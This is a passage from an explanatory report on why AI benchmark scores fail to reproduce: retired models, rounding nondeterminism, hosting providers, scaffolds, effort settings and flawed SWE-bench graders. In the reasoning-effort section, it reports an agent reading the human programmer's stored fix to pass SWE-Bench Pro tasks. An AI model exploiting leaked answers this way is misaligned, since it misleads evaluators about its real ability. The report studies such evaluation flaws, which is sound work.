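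The code summaries are a more serious case because the paper's claim failed to reproduce, as well as its numbers. Most of that study had used a Codex model that no longer exists. On GPT-3.5, the paper's proposed method still did slightly better than a simpler one for Java, but it now did worse for Python and PHP. For security flaws, the published figure falls within the range of the reruns, but the range is so wide that this is little evidence that the result reproduces.

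Missing scripts and unlisted software versions, however, caused more trouble than anything OpenAI did, including withdrawing models. Of the 85 papers, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 shared too little to be useful. Eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Retired models affected five of the 18 promising papers, while ten of the 18 did not specify the exact version in their code.

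Five studies from one field are a small sample, but a much larger survey supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers and found persistent gaps in code, version numbers and documentation, though these have improved modestly in recent years. Both teams also found that the badges conferences award for well-prepared code do not guarantee the code will run.

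Dated versions should help researchers who do record the details. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a dated version's output, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how well OpenAI keeps this promise.

### Changes outside the model

A service can get worse even when its model stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the drop to three unrelated changes to the product. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On March 26, it introduced a bug while trying to make the program's stored data more efficient. On April 16, it added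 a hidden instruction to write less, which combined with other instructions to make the code worse.

None of these changes affected the model's weights or the API, the paid interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. Running a benchmark through the API would not have revealed the decline. Running it inside Claude Code might have, but the tester could easily have blamed the model rather than these changes.

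Even Anthropic had trouble finding the cause. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic writes that its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* adds that internal testing had found the lower effort setting only slightly worse on most tasks. Anthropic's engineers could look up every change they had made, which an outside researcher could not do.

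Many chat services also adapt to each user, for example by using past conversations, so two testers with different histories may not be testing the same system. Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few services whose developer publishes any part of the hidden instructions. They see no reliable way for an outsider to separate the model from the rest of a chat service. If the service's version stayed fixed, researchers could still measure how well the whole product performs, but they could not explain its performance.

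### Missing probabilities

A hospital testing a model that suggests diagnoses needs to know how confident the model is in each suggestion. Most methods for estimating confidence use the probabilities that the model computes. Without access to them, the hospital can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage may have little to do with the computed probability.

Such workarounds can also favour closed models. To test a model's grammar, researchers prefer to check whether it gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. With a closed model, they have to ask the model which sentence is correct. This partly tests how well the model answers questions, which larger and more heavily trained models do better. A closed model could therefore outscore a smaller open one without knowing more grammar.

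Some companies return probabilities for the words their model wrote. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, that gives probabilities for words the researcher chooses.

### How rounding changes an answer

The same prompt can produce different answers even when the company changes nothing. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a model normally picks each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the text often varies because of the way computers round numbers.

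Computers store most fractions only approximately and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the 64-bit arithmetic of most programming languages:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it instead adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, each result rounds down to 1, so the order alone changes the total by almost 0.8%.

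A model's output depends on many long sums. The chip splits each sum into blocks, totals each block and adds the totals. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip splits the sums, and therefore how it rounds the results.

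A hosted model's answer can depend on how busy the service is, because the number of other customers using the server affects the size of the batch, the group of requests processed together. Engineers used to attribute most of the variation to parallel processing, since the many parts of a chip may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this is not the main cause. Repeatedly multiplying the same two tables of numbers on a graphics chip gives a result that is identical down to the last bit.

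A tiny rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead. Because every later token depends on the text before it, the two answers can diverge from that point.

The formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities explains why near-ties are so sensitive. With only two possible tokens, whose scores differ by d, the probability of the first is:

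p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A small change in d changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If rounding shifts d by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 moves by about 0.025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by about 0.001. Fu, Martínez and colleagues observed this pattern in real models in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They ran prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts and recorded the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

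The effect was similar in size for models from four companies, with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, running on four kinds of chip. Fu and colleagues infer that models differ in stability mainly because some produce longer answers or have more near-ties. If so, a tester could estimate how unstable an answer is from the probabilities in a single run, but only when those probabilities are available.

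### How much scores vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which were all the same for the first 102 tokens. The lab then rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

A model can word its response differently and still reach the same final answer, so variation in wording may not change scores. Yuan and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero, using 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. This table shows the standard deviation of the score (its typical distance from the average) across the set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the models. FP16 and FP32 are more precise number formats than BF16.

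| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three answers. The DeepSeek model is also a reasoning model, and its long chains of thought have more chances to diverge. On MATH500, more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, yet its score varied by only about a point.

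Averaging several runs removes most of this noise. When Yuan and colleagues picked tokens at random and ran the DeepSeek model on AIME, the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.4 points when they averaged 64.

Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found that they varied more in smaller ones. The results may differ because Fu's team used a single chip and changed the other prompts in the batch, while Yuan's team used two or four chips. Neither team tested a model close in size to the leading closed ones, so it is uncertain how much rounding affects those models' scores.

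### The cost of identical answers

Running a model entirely in FP32 almost eliminates the variation, but it takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. LayerCast, a compromise from Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

The other option is to fix the order of addition. LMSYS has built Thinking Machines Lab's method for doing this into SGLang, a free program for running language models. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a company that sells code-editing models, reports a slowdown of about 34%. A research group can accept that for an important experiment, but a company with millions of customers would be slowing its service for all of them to provide something few have asked for.

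Determinism helps with finding bugs and confirming that someone ran the experiment they described, but the average of many runs is a better estimate of how well a model performs. A deterministic server returns only one of the many answers that rounding could have produced, and that answer may be unusually good or bad.

Neither remedy is enough for agents, which use tools and act over many steps. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that one different token can lead an agent to make a different search or edit a different file, after which it is working on a different problem. Researchers can fix the random seed, but web pages and databases may still change between runs. A faithful rerun would need recordings of everything the agent's tools returned.

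### One open-weight model, many providers

An open-weight model seems to avoid these difficulties because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. But the largest ones need expensive hardware, so many researchers pay a hosting company to run them. Michaelov and colleagues recommend this as a cheap alternative to closed models and write that it solves the versioning problem. Tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, suggest that this claim is too optimistic.

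Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the provider. The scores differed between providers for every model. Epoch AI concluded that the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in how testers reach a model, and it found several ordinary causes:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once.
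- Some returned empty answers or stopped partway through, and some had a lower limit on the length of answers than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to do the test properly, and some providers did not allow that many.
- One provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting for reasoning effort from the service that passed on the requests, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at the low, medium and high settings.
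- Providers ran a newer model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than an established one, Qwen3.

The test was somewhat harsh on the providers because Epoch AI marked a question wrong if it still produced an error after three attempts. For its public results, Epoch AI normally retries until no errors remain. A less careful tester might not notice the errors at all.

Nearly all of these faults lower scores, making models look weaker than they are. They are most common just after a model's release, when demand for independent scores is highest. The choice of interface can also lower a score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, through its own interface than through the standard one that most providers support.

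A researcher who uses a hosted open-weight model therefore needs to record the provider, the date and the settings as well as the model's name. Results from an open-weight model are still easier to check than those from a closed one, because someone with enough hardware can run the original weights and find out whether the provider or the model caused a problem. Statistical tests can also sometimes detect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

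### When a closed model is the right choice

Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported scores alone are not a good reason to choose a closed model. Some would object that the most capable models are closed, so if researchers refused to study them, the public would know least about the most important systems. The paper's reply is that calling a model the most capable is itself a comparison, and closed models are poorly suited to comparisons.

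Reviewers often ask authors to compare a new method with the best system available. In 2023 the language researcher Anna Rogers proposed a rule for reviewers that a system that is not open and reasonably reproducible "cannot be considered a requisite baseline" (quoted in Willison, *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*). *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) also urges psychologists to favour open models.

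The objection is still strong, and Michaelov and colleagues do accept a single verified success as proof that an ability exists. The proof holds even if the company withdraws the service the next day, and researchers can use the result as a target for open models. A failure proves much less, because the same service might have succeeded with a higher effort setting, a different prompt or a provider that did not cut the answer short.

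Research on how a popular chatbot affects its users also has to use that chatbot, with its hidden instructions and filters. An open-weight substitute would be easier to control, but few of those users have used it.

Michaelov and colleagues' standard is probably too strict for ordinary test scores. A score from many runs of a dated version measures how well that service performed at the time, even if nobody can repeat the test later. Its value depends heavily on what the researchers keep. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all of GPT-4's replies, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see that the March version had listed the possible factors of 19997 without showing any of the divisions. Anyone can still check those replies, although OpenAI has since replaced the models that produced them.

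## How the test setup changes the score

A benchmark score depends on the test setup as well as the model, so two testers could get different scores from the same model even if the company never altered its service. Each tester has to word the prompt, choose the model's settings, supply tools, set time and hardware limits, and decide how many attempts to allow and which tasks to leave out.

### Prompts, answer formats and temperature

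GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions are fixed, but testers put different instructions around them. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running the test. One adds the words "Let's think step by step", while others require the model to end with a line in a set format, such as "Answer: B". The programs' default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Even the two programs from OpenAI use different prompts and temperatures.

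Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, and the model's score ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied by about as much. Prompt wording seems to matter little for modern reasoning models on simple tests.

Weaker models can lose many points to a strict answer format. In Epoch AI's own GPQA-Diamond runs, a reply scored zero if it did not give its answer letter in the required form. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% and open-mistral-7b scored 13%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing, so their scores reflect formatting more than knowledge of science.

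Instructions also affect agents. In AssistantBench, a test of finding information on the web, agents are told not to guess. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after it had found the information it needed.

Temperature can greatly change some models' scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran all of SWE-bench Verified ten times per set-up. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects, and test programs check the model's fixes. The open-weight model DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1, but about a third less, 20.4%, at temperature zero, which a tester might choose in the hope of repeatable results. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at 0.2 and at zero.

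### Reasoning effort

More reasoning usually raises scores, up to a point. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on that model, describes an effort setting that runs from 1 to 100. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work by typing commands into a computer, from 82.4% to 90.6%, but the model wrote roughly 2.5 times as much text. Most of the gain came well before the setting reached 100.

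The benefit of extra effort can disappear at the highest settings. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It solved 76 at the "high" setting and 73 at "xhigh", where it solved five tasks it had failed at "high" but failed eight it had solved. They ran each task only once at each setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The result is evidence that extra effort had stopped helping, but not that it did harm.

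Kapoor and colleagues had found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But for the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, less than an eighth of what gpt-oss-120B needs for GPQA-Diamond.

Higher effort can also change how a model gets its answers. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, gives the agent a copy of a software project, and the project's stored history can include the human programmer's later fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh". When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its "xhigh" score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models they tested scored lower at their top settings under these restrictions. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, made similar changes, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1%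 to 73.0%. Two testers who both report "SWE-Bench Pro at maximum effort" may therefore be measuring different things if their agents could look up different information.

### One attempt or several

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

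pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves every task 30% of the time. Its pass@4 is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. Suppose a second model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is also 30%, but its pass@4 is half of 1 − 0.4^4, or about 49%. The second model scores higher on a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

| | Every task solved 30% of the time | Half solved 60% of the time, half never |
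|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@4 | 76% | 49% |
| pass^4 | 0.8% | 6.5% |

Real models look more like the second column. Bjarnason and colleagues report that in one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88%. Readers can't calculate pass@k from a published pass@1 alone, because pass@k also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks.

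To estimate pass@k, researchers usually run each task m times, where m is larger than k, and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. If two of ten runs succeeded, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no success, so the task's pass@5 score is 78%.

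Pass@k is a fair measure when there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as a proof checker in mathematics. For a customer who has five candidate answers and no way to check them, pass@5 overstates how useful the model is.

Majority voting avoids this problem because it needs no answer key. The tester runs the model many times on each question and submits its most common answer. Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on questions where it tends to make the same mistake. With three votes and two possible answers, voting raises a 60% chance of a correct answer to 65% and lowers a 30% chance to 22%. More votes make both changes larger.

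Scores with and without voting often appear side by side. The 2025 article *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* lists three results on GPQA-Diamond: 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with several lines of reasoning run in parallel; 84.6% for Grok 3, with a majority vote over 64 tries; and 79.7% for o3-mini, at its high effort setting. The five-point gap between o3-mini and the other two could be due to the methods as easily as to the models.

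### Scaffolds and tools

A scaffold can be very simple. Anthropic once tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, in a loop that ran until the model ended it. Other scaffolds add a planning stage, or generate several solutions and pick one.

Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Earlier, Brand and Denain (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025) measured 33% for a version of DeepSeek R1 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt.

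The effect can be even larger. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 39 tasks in which an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. Codex CLI is OpenAI's scaffold, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and CORE-Agent dates from the original version of this benchmark.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 94.9% | not tested |
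| Claude Code | not tested | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |

Effort settings varied across the table, but GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort in both Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, so effort cannot explain that 44-point gap. Nadgir and colleagues traced much of it to how the agent worked. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. This worked well when the paper's code had first run cleanly, but succeeded only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

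The scaffold can also determine whether one model beats another. In Bjarnason and colleagues' minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 scored about twice as high as DeepSWE-preview (63.5% versus 31.4%). The two models scored nearly the same (34.9% and 34.4%) in R2E-Gym, the scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it.

Such reversals may be unusual. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga in which scores shifted but the ranking of models stayed stable. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general research tasks. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; with those runs counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. One scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so the gap may not be due entirely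 to how the scaffolds organised the work.

Better-known scaffolds do not always produce higher scores. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of two models, meaning roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The companies' own programming tools did not clearly outperform METR's general scaffolds, although many people had expected them to. Claude Code came out ahead for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of simulated resamplings of the data, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR suggests one reason is that companies design these tools for use alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no user was present.

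### Hardware and time limits

The computing resources available to an agent affect its score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Anthropic kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same and changed only the resource limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts.

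Two effects produced this increase. Under the strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could shut down a task, and 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, which made the test easier.

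In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model to data. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which uses up the memory before they have written any code if the limit is tight. Others code the mathematics themselves and stay well within the limit. The first approach can therefore pass or fail depending on how much memory the tester provides.

Other benchmarks are less sensitive. On a sample of 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. OpenAI also found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail solely because of the operating system or software versions.

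Time limits can hide a success. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired a fault in a paper's code and computed the right answer, but the run counted as a failure because the 45-minute limit expired before the software collected the answer. A token limit could have a similar effect, so METR repeated its Claude Code test with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the result barely changed.

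### Omitted tasks and changes between releases

Developers sometimes leave out tasks that do not run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score of 80% on 477 tasks would become 76.3% on the full set if the model failed the other 23, and 80.9% if it solved them all. The actual effect is probably much smaller. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and for 11 of the 16, at least one earlier run had succeeded.

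Tools, effort and the number of runs changed as well. These are the set-ups that three developers used for SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Tasks | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command, file-editing and planning tools |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
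| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 runs |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini onwards | 477 | Average of 4 runs, where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command, file and submission tools; average of 10 runs |

Increasing the number of runs from 5 to 25 only makes the score steadier, but turning reasoning on can by itself raise the score. Part of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may come from turning reasoning on, and readers cannot tell how much from the published scores alone.

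OpenAI kept its SWE-bench method fairly steady but changed how it tested models on AIME, a mathematics competition. It took a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and was also reporting results with tools. It warned readers in a footnote not to compare these directly with results from models without tools.

Test methods can change for ordinary reasons. If several runs crash just before a launch, a company may average the ones that worked. A tester may also improve a poor method. Epoch AI rebuilt its SWE-bench setup in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and now leaves the older results out of its main chart so that readers do not mistake gains from the new scaffold for progress in AI.

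### How well reported scores match independent runs

With so many choices available, a developer could easily pick a set-up that flatters its model. On GPQA-Diamond, there is little sign that developers have done so. Epoch AI compared reported scores for eight leading models, one from each developer, with its own runs:

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
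| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral's figure came from an outside tester, and the company endorsed it. The other seven reported scores were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average, a gap that chance could easily produce. Each of Epoch AI's scores has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so this comparison could detect a large exaggeration but not a small one.

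At least one mismatch was larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but could not identify which ones because testers often do not publish their prompts and temperatures.

The close match on GPQA-Diamond is good evidence that developers report honestly on a simple test. It is much weaker evidence about agent benchmarks, where two honest testers can easily get scores ten points apart.

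### Comparing models or finding their limits

Ranking models requires treating them alike, while finding out the most a model can do requires the best scaffold available. SWE-bench serves both purposes with a main leaderboard that accepts any system and a separate one that runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The Center for AI Safety also takes the uniform approach in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for fairness.

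Using the same scaffold for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 49 points. When each model runs in its own developer's scaffold, GPT-5.4 leads by 2.6 points, or one task. The second comparison probably better reflects what the models can do, because GPT-5.4 was plainly capable of tasks it failed in CORE-Agent.

If developers choose a scaffold for each model, they may keep adjusting it until it fits the benchmark, and the gain in score may not carry over to other work. Even without such tuning, the choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 74.2% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, just above the 74.0% it lists for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek got this score with mini-SWE-agent, in line with the benchmark's official rules. It also ran the model in seven other set-ups, where the scores ranged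 from 65.5% to 72.6%, all below Opus 5's figure. DeepSeek describes these results as robust, and the model does work reasonably well in every set-up. But its scores vary by almost 9 points across the eight set-ups, so a lead of 0.2 points means little.

Testers who can afford it can report both kinds of result. *RevengeBench* (2026), which asks models to work out a game-playing program's rules from its behaviour, compares all its models in mini-SWE-agent and reports GPT-5.5's result in Codex separately, as an upper limit. At low effort, switching to Codex improved GPT-5.5's score from 0.15 to 0.12 (lower is better). Raising the effort as well brought the total improvement to 47%.

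## Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

A faulty grader can also distort a model's score, lowering it by rejecting correct answers or raising it by accepting wrong ones. In 2026, reviewers found many errors of both kinds in leading tests of programming, mathematics and physics.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users report problems with these projects as "issues", and a programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was just before the change, but not the tests.

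Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Others already pass on the old code and check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Building a benchmark this way takes little work because the projects' programmers have already written the tests. But they wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and another programmer might solve the same problem differently. To remove unfair tasks, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three engineers per task, and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

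### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It described its audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

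| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

One over-strict test comes from pylint, a project that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs. The task is to make the tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human programmer's fix added a function, `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests load by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its work.

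One task is based on a pull request to the mathematics library sympy that fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, a function that misses zero as a solution to certain equations, but the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so unfair tests were likely to be more common among them. The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The full share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. O3 solved those reliably, so their tests are not impossibly strict, but some may be too lenient.

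If the 82 flawed tasks were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to it.

### Fixes recalled from memory

Some models did solve tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. The tests for one of these, from the website-building toolkit Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Unfair tests like this give an advantage to models trained on the original fix.

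OpenAI then looked for signs that other companies' models had memorized the tasks too. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, adapting its approach. Because GPT-5 was given the original fix, a separate model judged how much of each answer was new information and whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

All three models had memorized some of the fixes. Given a task's number and part of its description, GPT-5.2 identified the right file and method and the exact condition the programmer added. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the file and the lines changed in another task, and quoted the programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from the task's number alone.

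This is convincing evidence that the models had seen at least some of the tasks in training. But OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled, so nobody can calculate how many points memorization added to the scores. The company stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Scale AI, 2025) presented 1,865 harder problems from 41 projects, 18 of them private codebases owned by start-ups, and described every task as human-verified. OpenAI reported results on the 731 public tasks, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

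In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

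The two counts are not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming an initial opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. Outsiders cannot easily check the verdicts because OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks after either audit, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Without those labels, other testers cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate their scores.

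### How a model can score 80% on a partly broken test

If every broken task in SWE-Bench Pro were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, more engineers chose this as the main flaw than any other. The agents judged it the main flaw in 4.1%, or about 30 tasks. Weak tests cannot fully explain the best model's passes on broken tasks, because even if it had passed all 69 of these, it would still have passed at least 36 with some other main flaw.

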